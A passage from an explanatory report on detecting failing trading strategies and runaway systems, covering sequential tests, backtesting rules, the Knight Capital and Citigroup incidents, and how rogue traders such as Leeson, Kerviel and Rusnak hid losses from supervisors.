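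The table below shows his results for the largest drawdown and the longest recovery during a strategy's first three years, assuming an annual standard deviation of 10%. Each cell gives the typical case, then the level that one strategy in ten exceeds.

| Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown | Longest time to regain a peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.5%, 24.5% | 1.3 years, 2.5 years |
| 1 | 11.6%, 18.9% | 0.9 years, 1.8 years |
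| 1.5 | 9.7%, 15.1% | 0.6 years, 1.3 years |
| 2 | 8.4%, 12.6% | 0.5 years, 0.9 years |

Landolfi then kept the Sharpe ratio at 1 and changed the pattern of the returns. For strategies with steady small gains and rare large losses, the one-in-ten drawdown was 1.32 times as deep as in the normal case, although the typical drawdown was slightly shallower. Drawdowns in trend-following strategies were about as deep as in the normal case but took about 8% longer to recover from. Uncertainty about the Sharpe ratio made the one-in-ten drawdown 1.23 times as deep and the largest loss below the starting value 1.48 times as large. Landolfi says this uncertainty has a bigger effect than any trading style, which is true of three of his four measures but not of the largest drawdown. His trading styles are simplified, and he did not fit them to real funds.

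Landolfi also studied long memory, the tendency of good periods to follow good ones and bad periods to follow bad ones over long stretches. The Hurst exponent, H, measures it. In an ordinary random walk, H is 0.5 and the spread of possible results grows with the square root of time. With long memory, H is higher and the spread grows faster. At H = 0.6, the one-in-ten drawdown over three years was about twice as deep as at 0.5, and at 0.7 it was four times as deep.

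These multiples come almost entirely from the faster-growing spread. When Landolfi adjusted the simulations to give every case the same spread after three years, strategies with long memory had shallower drawdowns than ordinary ones. Long memory is a danger mainly to managers who estimate a year's risk by multiplying the daily standard deviation by 15.8.

Long memory also slows detection, because the average of a long record settles more slowly. With H = 0.6, the 1.5 years needed to detect a fall of 2 becomes about seven years. Few managers could rely on the seven-year figure, though, because estimates of H from three years of daily results are noisy and biased, according to Landolfi. He recommends trying several values of H as a stress test.

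### The triple penance rule

A manager who decides to wait also needs to know how long a healthy strategy takes to recover. In *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, Bailey and López de Prado found that recovery takes three times as long as the fall, under the standard assumptions that results are normally distributed and that each period's result is independent of the last.

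The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose a strategy earns μ a year on average, with a standard deviation of σ. After t years, there is a 5% chance that its loss since the start exceeds:

1.645σ√t − μt

At first the noise term dominates and this loss grows. It reaches its maximum at t = (1.645σ/2μ)² and returns to zero at t = (1.645σ/μ)², so the recovery takes three times as long as the descent. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, the low point comes after about eight months and the strategy breaks even after about 2.7 years. A higher ratio shortens both periods in the same proportion, so the recovery still takes three times as long, and the choice of 5% doesn't affect this either.

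Real results are often serially correlated, meaning that one month's result partly predicts the next. Bailey and López de Prado found such correlation in monthly hedge fund indices from 1990 to 2013, and it reduced the recovery multiple to as little as 1.6, according to a summary by CAIA, an association for investment analysts. They also estimate that ignoring serial correlation can understate a hedge fund's potential loss by as much as 70%.

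A fund that ignores serial correlation in returns could dismiss good managers, because losses that reach its limit would be common even though it calculated them to be rare. Bailey and López de Prado estimate that some hedge funds may be firing more than three times as many skilled portfolio managers as they consider acceptable. A fund willing to dismiss 5% of its skilled managers by mistake would then dismiss more than 15%. The estimate is of what a badly calculated limit would do, and a record of how dismissed managers performed afterwards would strengthen it.

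### Tests that a manager can run every day

The 6.2/Δ² formula assumes that the manager tests once, on a date fixed in advance, using results that begin when the failure begins. But she doesn't know when the failure began. If she runs the 5% test every evening on a growing record, every healthy strategy will eventually fail it by chance, and she will dismiss it.

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score of disappointing results:

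score today = max(0, score yesterday − δz − δ²/2)

Here z is the day's result minus the expected result, divided by the standard deviation, and δ is the fall she wants to detect, in daily standard deviations, which is 0.2 for the example strategy. A $4,500 loss is one standard deviation below the expected $500 gain, so it adds 0.18 to the score, while a day with exactly the expected gain subtracts 0.02. The score can't go below zero, so good results before a failure can't offset the losses after it. The manager investigates when the score reaches a threshold, h.

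A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and slower detection. For a fall of Δ in the annual Sharpe ratio, a standard approximation gives both times in years:

average time to a false alarm = 2(eʰ − h − 1) / Δ²

average time to detect a failure = 2(e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / Δ²

| Fall in annual Sharpe ratio | Average detection time, one false alarm every 5 years | Average detection time, one false alarm every 20 years |
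|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 65 trading days | 91 trading days |
| 10 | 23 trading days | 30 trading days |

In a 2003 paper, the statistician Emmanuel Yashchin, with Philips and Stein, applied CUSUM to fund managers who try to beat a market benchmark. They noted a common claim that it takes 40 years to determine whether a portfolio outperforms its benchmark. Their method took 40 months to detect a manager who was only matching the benchmark.

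Much of that improvement probably comes from requiring less evidence before raising an alarm. The approximation above also gives about 40 months for a fall of 0.5, provided the investor accepts a false alarm roughly every seven years. That rate is reasonable if an alarm only prompts a closer look, which is the method's intended use, but too high if an alarm means dismissal. The method is still in use. Morgan Stanley's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) describes a version that adds peer comparisons, though it says that no independent party has tested the approach.

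Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, tested a newer sequential method on investment factors. A factor ranks stocks by some characteristic, such as recent price changes, to try to predict their returns. The method treats evidence as money in a betting game. Every day they bet that a factor's predictive power has fallen below the level that covers its trading costs, and they start a new bet each day because the decline could begin at any time. They retire the factor when the combined winnings reach 1,260. This threshold guarantees that a healthy factor lasts on average at least 1,260 trading days, or five years, before it is wrongly retired.

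The new method took a median of 204 to 322 trading days to retire simulated factors that had lost their predictive power, depending on how the power faded. That is most of a year or longer, even though the method was built for this purpose and the simulated data were clean. A CUSUM test calibrated by simulation was about as fast. Over ten simulated years, the new method wrongly retired 0.5% to 1.5% of healthy factors when daily results were weakly correlated, but 8.5% when the correlation reached 0.4.

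Qu and colleagues also compared their method for choosing factors with three looser procedures, including an ordinary statistical test repeated every day, on ten years of Chinese share prices. When a simple script proposed the factors, the looser procedures accepted 5 to 11 times as many factors that later proved too weak as their method did. But their method took about 500 trading days to accept a good factor, and its portfolio had a lower Sharpe ratio than one built without any test.

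### Counting the days with unusually large losses

Bank regulators watch for a different failure, a risk model that understates how much the bank could lose. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced backtesting as a regulatory check for this. Each day with a loss above the model's value-at-risk counts as an exception, and at the 99% level an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions a year.

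For the bank as a whole, the Basel Committee treats up to four exceptions as normal (the green zone). Five to nine put the bank in the amber zone, where a multiplier used to set its capital rises from 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.92. At ten or more, in the red zone, the multiplier is 2 and the supervisor may withdraw permission to use the model.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows how often such cut-offs would be wrong. The table gives the chance that a bank stays below each cut-off. The last column uses the limit for a single trading desk, which loses permission to use its internal model at 13 exceptions.

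| True share of days with an exception | Fewer than 5 exceptions | Fewer than 10 exceptions | Fewer than 13 exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 77.9% | 96.0% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 51.8% |

A cut-off of five exceptions wrongly flags 10.8% of accurate models and misses 43.9% of models that produce twice as many exceptions as they should. The Committee adopted the three zones because it concluded that no single cut-off keeps both errors low. The desk limit is very lenient, since a desk whose losses exceed the model's prediction five times as often as they should still has about an even chance of passing each year.

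Counting exceptions is also a poor way to detect a lost edge, because a strategy can stop making money without its bad days getting much worse. When the example strategy fails, its expected number of exceptions rises from 2.5 a year to about 4, still within the range the Committee treats as normal for a bank.

### False alarms across many strategies

A firm that runs many strategies needs automatic alarms, and the simplest one goes off when a strategy loses more than some multiple of its standard deviation in a day. If daily results are normally distributed, a healthy strategy falls more than three standard deviations below its average on 0.135% of days. With 1,000 healthy strategies, a three-standard-deviation threshold would produce about 1.35 false alarms a day, or about 340 a year. Correlation between the strategies doesn't change that average, but it makes the alarms arrive in clusters,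 often on days when managers are busiest.

Real results have more extreme days than a normal distribution would produce. Statisticians measure this with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and ranged from 2.2 to 11.3 in Landolfi's simulated strategies. The right-hand column below uses a Student t distribution with six degrees of freedom, a common model for such data, which has an excess kurtosis of 3.

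| Alarm threshold, in daily standard deviations | False alarms a year on 1,000 strategies, normal results | False alarms a year, more extreme days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 340 | about 1,300 |
| 4.5 | about 1 | about 190 |
| 10 | practically none | about 2 |

A firm that raised its threshold to 4.5 to get one false alarm a year could therefore face nearly four false alarms a week. It would do better to set the threshold from its own past results, although a few years of data include few of the most extreme days.

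One-day alarms are also poor at detecting when a strategy has lost its edge. The failing example strategy would trigger the three-standard-deviation alarm after about 390 trading days on average, compared with 740 for a healthy one. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate would detect the failure in about 100 days because it adds up many shortfalls too small to stand out individually.

A software fault is far easier to catch than a faded edge. Suppose the same strategy starts sending duplicate orders and loses $50,000 in an hour, ten times its daily standard deviation. Even if extreme days are fairly common, a loss that large happens by chance only about twice a year across 1,000 strategies, so someone can investigate every one. The fault also costs less than the faded edge, which loses $77,500 on average before the manager can be reasonably sure it has faded.

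"Within hours or days" is therefore accurate for failures that are large compared with a strategy's ordinary swings. To meet the 5% and 80% standard in one trading day, the average daily result must fall by about 2.5 daily standard deviations. To meet it in five days, the average must fall by about 1.1. Faulty software can cause much larger drops, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, and so can an order entered with an extra zero, but the loss of a strategy's edge hardly ever causes a drop of even this size. Meeting the same standard takes about 1.5 years if the annual Sharpe ratio falls by 2, and 25 years if it falls by 0.5. A well-designed sequential test that tolerates occasional false alarms usually still needs most of a year or more. Failure is even harder to detect in strategies that make steady gains until a rare large loss, because their daily results can look excellent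 until the day of the loss.

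## How a loss is turned into a stop

Even after someone notices a loss, it keeps growing until the trading stops, so a loss limit caps the loss only if the halt is immediate. The faulty strategy that loses $50,000 in an hour loses about $830 a minute, so a system that halts it automatically at a loss of $15,000 does so after 18 minutes. If a manager has to stop it instead, and needs another ten minutes to notice the loss, decide what it means and find the right control, the loss grows by about another $8,300.

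### From a position to a halt

Firms that trade by algorithm calculate profit and loss throughout the day as well as in the evening. The live figure is quick but provisional, because nobody has yet reconciled the trades or verified the prices.

| Step | What happens | Automatic or human |
|---|---|---|
| Check before sending | Software compares each order with limits on price, size and total exposure | Automatic |
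| Live position and result | Software updates the book after each trade and revalues it | Automatic |
| Alert | Staff receive a warning that a figure has passed a limit | Automatic if the firm has built it, otherwise someone must watch a screen |
| Decision | Someone judges whether the cause is a fault, bad luck or a wrong figure | Human, unless the firm has set a limit that halts trading by itself |
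| Halt | The firm cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones | Either |
| Remaining positions | The firm keeps, hedges or sells what it holds | Mostly human |

A kill switch is a control that immediately halts a system's orders. It doesn't reverse completed trades, so the firm can keep losing money on the positions it still holds.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case, describes the morning in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

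Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders without end if activated.

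In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The technician who copied the new code to the router's eight servers missed one, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth began sending child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached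 the router.

In trying to fill 212 small customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second. They covered 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought in 80 stocks and about $3.15 billion of short positions in the other 74. (A short position comes from selling shares the firm doesn't own, which it must buy back later.)

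Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up at the open, so detection was not the main problem. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because these were collecting in the 33 Account, an internal account that held trades from several sources. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when volume was high, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

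The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. Positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so the account probably passed its limit almost immediately. The purchases and short sales nearly offset each other, leaving a net position of only $350 million against a gross total of $6.65 billion. A control based only on the net position would have understated the problem by a factor of 19.

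Knight had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology staff, who tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The router handled roughly 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have been disruptive, which may partly explain the delay.

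Knight already had the kind of control that might have helped. In a footnote, the SEC notes that some strategies of one trading group shut down automatically when their losses exceeded a limit. The router had no such limit, perhaps because the firm thought of those strategies as taking risk and of the router as merely delivering orders.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not examine whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

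*SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a jrvarma.in blog post published days after the order, calls the untested change of 2005 the biggest failure and disputes some of the SEC's other criticisms. The writer argues that code called only by other code does not normally need its own controls, just as a program doesn't check a user's password again in every routine. The comparison is not convincing here, because Knight's earlier controls could approve each customer order correctly and still miss the excess orders, which originated inside the router. Only comparing what entered the router with what left it would have revealed them.

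### What the rules require

The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and it covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. They must have controls reasonably designed to do two things before an order reaches the market:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- block erroneous orders, meaning those outside set limits on price or size and those that appear to be duplicates.

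The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. A screen like PMON shows trades after they happen, so it cannot meet a requirement to prevent orders. The Knight case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

Around the time the rule took effect, Knight had assessed itself and concluded that it complied. The assessment consisted largely of listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

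The EU's main rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6. They cover more of the steps between an order and a halt:

- **Before an order leaves.** The firm must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages it sends. It must also limit how often an algorithm repeats a strategy. After a set number of repetitions the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
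- **During trading.** The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor the algorithms in real time. Their systems must produce alerts within five seconds of the event.
- **After a trade.** The firm must be able to calculate its exposure, and that of each trader and client, in real time.
- **In an emergency.** The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its waiting orders on every exchange immediately, and to identify the algorithm, trader, desk or client behind each order. It also needs arrangements for managing the positions that remain.

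In an answer to firms, the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, interpreted the emergency requirement to mean that a firm must be able to cancel all its orders at once but doesn't have to connect all its systems to a single button (ESMA, 2017).

RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds but only a "timely" human response. Neither the market access rule nor these parts of RTS 6 specifically require trading to stop when losses reach a set amount. They focus on orders and exposure. This is sensible for a runaway system, because its positions become abnormal before its losses do. Knight's eventual loss, for example, was only about 7% of its gross position.

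A loss limit is more useful for a strategy whose orders all look normal but lose money, because such a strategy could pass every check on price, size and repetition for months.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had most of these controls in London when a trader there made an input error on a UK public holiday. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large UK banks and investment firms, fined it another £33.9 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the incident.

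The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of as the value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order became a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value, but missed the mistake because the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale. The field's price feed was unavailable, and the software had substituted a price of −1. The correct value appeared elsewhere on the screen.

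At 08:56 the order system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The others were for soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. A final window showed the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value stopped | Value left |
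|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | none | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Blocks on entry to the trading algorithm | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | about $25 billion |

The algorithm spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order at 09:10. That was still about 24 times the intended amount. A leading index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

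A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the firm had never introduced one in London. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it again until after the incident. At the higher threshold, it suspended only eight orders.

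The human monitoring did even less. Within six seconds of the orders reaching the algorithm, the software issued 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate them. Its staff were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). That team emailed about the problem at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later after getting no reply.

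The trader found the error at 09:07 by looking at the live risk system. It showed a position of −$800 million, and growing quickly, when the position should have been about +$1.1 billion to offset a client's trade. The trader recognised the mistake because they knew what the number should be. Finding and cancelling the order took another three and a half minutes and several attempts.

Citigroup's supervisors had repeatedly criticised its trading controls before 2022. After an accident in 2018 that cost $2.7 million, the firm recognised that its monitoring software did not rank alerts by size, so staff dealt with them in sequence. Any system that raises hundreds of false alarms a year needs to rank its alerts in some way, or the important ones will be easy to miss.

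### What supervisors have found since

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Some firms, however, had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. The FCA required two of the firms to attest formally that they would make progress, according to its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

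The finding about controls is moderately reassuring. The FCA relied on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings, and such evidence can miss a fault that nobody has thought of, as Knight's own self-assessment did.

EU supervisors examined the same controls in 2024, prompted by the sudden fall in Nordic share prices that had coincided with Citigroup's sales. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that their practices varied and were "not always robust". Its guidance, which ESMA (2026) describes as non-binding, addresses several of the weaknesses in the two cases:

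- A block that a trader or desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders must not get around one by splitting an order.
- Dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as entering the order's details again.
- Firms should compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, so that a looping algorithm cannot exceed it. Knight's router had lost this check in 2005.
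- A firm that uses someone else's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

*FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, still finds brokers that set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds or don't document why their thresholds are reasonable. The publication lists problems found in examinations but doesn't show how common they are. An automatic limit set far too high offers little protection, as with Citigroup's $2 billion limit on individual stock orders, which the bank cut to $250 million three days after the incident.

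### The cost of stopping on a loss

Halting a runaway order router early is nearly always right. When a strategy is losing money on normal orders, the firm also has to decide whether to sell its positions, and selling can turn a temporary loss into a permanent one.

The best-known example is from August 2007, when many hedge funds that picked shares with statistical models suffered sudden losses. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy of this type. Each day the strategy bought shares that had done worse than the average the day before and sold short those that had done better. With $1 of purchases and $1 of short sales for each dollar of capital, it lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. The standard deviation of its daily returns in 2006 had been about 0.5%.

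Funds usually borrowed to enlarge such small returns. The table shows hypothetical results for a fund with $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales per dollar of capital, which multiplies each day's result by four. It leaves out trading costs, which would worsen the results of the funds that sold.

| What the fund did | Result by Thursday evening | Result by Friday evening |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its full position | −25.1% | −7.4% |
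| Halved its position on Wednesday evening | −20.3% | −10.8% |
| Sold everything on Wednesday evening | −15.4% | −15.4% |
| Sold everything on Thursday evening | −25.1% | −25.1% |

Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. This pushed prices against other funds with similar holdings. Some of those funds then reached their own loss limits and sold too, which deepened the losses. Prices recovered once the selling eased, and the quick rebound fits this explanation well. They presented it as a hypothesis because they worked from simulated returns and had no records of the funds' actual trades.

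If they are right, the loss limits worked as intended and still made matters worse. Wednesday's loss was more than five ordinary standard deviations, which by the usual statistics is strong evidence that something has changed. But the change was in who was selling, and the strategy still worked. Managers cannot tell from a profit figure alone whether a loss comes from other funds' forced sales, and is likely to reverse, or from a strategy that has stopped working. They need other evidence, such as whether similar strategies are losing money at the same time. The same difficulty arises with any drawdown limit, including those that developers set for AI traders.

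One episode does not show that loss limits cost more than they save. Nobody could have known on Thursday evening that a rebound would come on Friday. Another three days like the first three would have left the fund that kept its full position with about 56% of its original capital, and its lenders might well have forced it to sell before then.

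## Concealed trades and false prices

The funds that lost money in August 2007 knew how much they were losing. But a supervisor can also receive a profit figure that arrives on time and is wrong because the person whose trading it measures has altered its inputs. These include the recorded quantities, the marks and the valuation adjustments. Traders and fund managers have altered all three, and official investigations have reconstructed several cases in detail.

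### The account missing from Barings' reports

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses made by Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore. He put losing trades in an account numbered 88888 and kept that account out of his reports to London. The prices were not the problem, because futures have a public closing price every day. According to The Herald, Leeson claimed throughout to be making profits, and Barings saw him as a star performer. By the end of February the account had lost about £830 million.

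Unauthorised trading at Barings went on for more than two years without managers detecting it, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Most of the loss came at the end. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* attributes a quarter of the loss to a single day and puts the total at £927 million after the open positions were closed.

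Comparing the bank's records with the exchange's statements should have revealed the account. But according to Finance Train's *Barings Bank*, Leeson was in charge of both the trading and the back office, which made that comparison. The Independent reported that he told staff to shred copies of the account's records and that he gave the external auditor false information. An internal document had advised Barings to split his responsibilities.

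The exchange collected losses in cash, so London was sending Singapore money to cover losses missing from its own reports. Someone there could have asked why a profitable business needed so much cash. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) blamed a failure of internal controls "of the most basic kind" (quoted in The Independent). The Chancellor told Parliament that no auditor, supervisor or regulator had detected the true position before the collapse (Hansard, 1995). Colleagues found the account only after Leeson had left Singapore.

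### A hidden profit at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel's desk at the French bank Société Générale sold options to customers and hedged them, so his book should have carried little market risk. From 2005 he also bet on the direction of share prices, and later of share indices. He hid these positions with fictitious trades that seemed to offset them, which made both his risk and his profit look small. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, counts 947 such trades.

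Kerviel's reported earnings for 2007 were €43 million, while his hidden positions had made about €1.5 billion. Unlike an honest trader whose reported profit is too low, he had reason to keep quiet. He could not explain a gain that large without revealing positions of up to €30 billion, on a desk with a limit of €125 million.

To hide a gain he had realised, he recorded a false loss. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. This took €22.7 million off his profit without changing his position. He also used false valuation adjustments, which the bank checked only at the end of the month. The largest, in January 2008, hid nearly €1.5 billion.

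That month he built a €49 billion position that would gain if share indices rose. The bank found it on 20 January, closed it over the next three days and lost €6.4 billion. The hidden gain from 2007 reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

The inspectors concluded that staff had mostly followed their procedures, but that the bank lacked the checks that would have exposed the fraud. It had no checks on cancelled trades or on positions with a very large face value. The desk manager compared the desk's net position with its limit, but the fictitious trades kept the net position small. He did not use the software that explained each day's profit, which should have shown the SolarWorld trades as a large loss on new business.

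Managers also overlooked evidence that Kerviel could not easily remove. His main book had excess cash of €1.3 billion at the end of 2007, thirty times his reported earnings for the year. Eurex, the exchange where he traded index futures, sent two letters to ask about his trading. In one, it mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours.

The discovery was partly luck. On 7 January 2008 a daily report showed an enormous exposure to a small broker from eight fictitious trades. Staff suspected a data error and asked Kerviel about it. One of them later admitted she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades and the warning disappeared. But the staff who calculated the bank's capital requirements used data sent on 8 January, before the cancellation, and a week later their result was far too high.

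Kerviel gave them a new explanation and named a different counterparty. A manager then suggested phoning that firm on Saturday 19 January, and the call showed that the trades did not exist.

The inspectors also concluded that no manager had known about the fraud, but Kerviel has disputed this. The bank was investigating itself, so that conclusion deserves more caution than the sums of money, which the inspectors checked against outside records for most products.

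### Prices that passed through the trader

John Rusnak traded currencies for Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks. He claimed to exploit small price differences between options and currencies, but most of his real trades were simple bets on exchange rates. From about 1997 he hid his losses mainly with fake options, which the bank counted as valuable assets. He also manipulated the exchange rates that the bank used to value his positions.

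Rusnak had access to those rates because of an attempt to save work and money, according to the *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002) by Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group. In 2000 a risk control analyst built a spreadsheet to collect rates from Reuters, the financial data company, so that nobody had to check them by hand. Rusnak said he needed the rates to monitor his own risk, so the bank routed them through his personal computer before they reached the people who checked him.

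In July 2000 a second analyst noted that a trader could manipulate the rates. Her colleague replied that the bank would not pay $10,000 for a separate data feed. The following spring she and her successor obtained the spreadsheet and found that the cells for the yen and the euro, Rusnak's main currencies, had links that bypassed Reuters. The bank took about six more months to fix this, and nobody investigated whether he had exploited it. His prices matched independent ones at the time of the repair, which reassured the auditors, but he had apparently stopped altering them in April 2001, around the time the analysts got their copy.

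Rusnak's loss limit of $200,000 a month applied to his reported results, which the false rates kept within the limit. His true cumulative loss rose from $300.8 million at the end of 2000 to $674 million a year later, an average of about $1.5 million per trading day, or more than seven times his monthly limit. Meanwhile, an internal report showed the bank's currency trading revenue doubling to $13.6 million.

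Nobody at Allfirst reconciled Rusnak's daily profit and loss with the bank's general ledger, the main accounting record. The investigators believe doing so would have revealed wild swings and frequent breaches of the limit.

The auditors also came close to finding the fraud. In August 2000 they checked 25 trades, but only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were false, so checking one had about a 50% chance of exposing the fraud. Checking five would have raised the chance to about 97%.

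Eventually, a back-office supervisor noticed two trade tickets on an employee's desk with no confirmations attached. The employee had not been contacting the Asian banks named on such trades, which would have meant phoning them in the middle of the night. When he did, at the end of January 2002, the banks had no record of the options. The total loss was $691.2 million.

Infinity Q, a New York investment firm, used an outside pricing service, but its founder could change the service's calculations. The firm's two funds held private contracts, with no exchange price, on how much market prices would swing. According to the US Department of Justice, James Velissaris, the founder and chief investment officer, told investors that a Bloomberg service valued the contracts independently. The SEC alleged in *James Velissaris* (2022) that he altered the service's inputs and manipulated its code from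 at least 2017.

According to the SEC's (2022) complaint against Velissaris, the funds' reported value was more than $1 billion too high by September 2020. The funds claimed to manage about $3 billion, so perhaps a third of it did not exist. Velissaris pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

The obvious check was to get the contract terms from the banks on the other side and revalue the contracts. The auditor did look at the terms, but Velissaris supplied falsified versions. He also invented minutes for valuation committee meetings that never took place, according to the CFTC (2022), the US derivatives regulator. Infinity Q removed him in February 2021, after the SEC began investigating.

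### Marks at the edge of the range

JPMorgan Chase's case is harder to classify, because most of its misleading marks fell within the range of dealers' quotes. In 2012 its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held credit derivatives with a face value of up to $157 billion. Their value depended on how likely groups of companies were to default. Until early January the office generally marked its positions near the midpoint of dealers' quotes.

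As losses grew, the office began to choose marks closer to the favourable end of the range. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reproduces a spreadsheet in which a junior trader tracked, for five days in March, the difference between the reported losses and the losses at midpoint prices. By 16 March the office had reported a loss of $161 million for the year, compared with $593 million at midpoint prices. The gap had grown by more than $130 million since the previous day, but the office reported a loss of only $3.9 million for 16 March.

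A separate group at the bank checked the marks, but its tolerances were wide for a portfolio this size. On one major US credit index, a mark could differ from the midpoint by up to six basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). One basis point was worth nearly $50 million to the office, so a mark could pass the check and still understate the loss by almost $300 million.

A limit on the price difference therefore needs a second limit in dollars. The checkers also need to add up the differences across all positions, as the junior trader did. If the marks were unbiased, many of the differences would cancel out.

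The traders eventually warned their managers on 20 March, when they reported a daily loss of $43 million, by far their largest of the year, and wrote in the accompanying note that the reported result lagged the market by $600 million to $800 million. Three days later the head of the office ordered them to stop trading, but the favourable marking continued. On 10 April, the first trading day after press reports had identified the office as the source of the trades, the office reported a $6 million loss for the day and changed it to $400 million 90 minutes later.

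An internal review on 10 May generally upheld the marks as consistent with industry practice. It accepted a first-quarter loss of $719 million, although midpoint prices would have produced a loss of about $1.2 billion.

The firms that had traded with the office valued the same contracts themselves, and their collateral disputes with the office peaked at $690 million. In May the bank's deputy chief risk officer told the office to mark its positions as the bank's investment banking division did, using midpoints from an independent service. In June, investigators heard recorded calls in which the traders disparaged their own marks. The bank then added $660 million to its first-quarter loss.

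The evidence is less complete about motives than about prices because the main traders declined to speak to the Subcommittee. The false marks were not the main reason for the eventual loss of at least $6.2 billion. The office breached its risk limits and advisory thresholds more than 330 times between January and April, and managers mostly ignored the warnings or raised the limits.

### Independence from the trader

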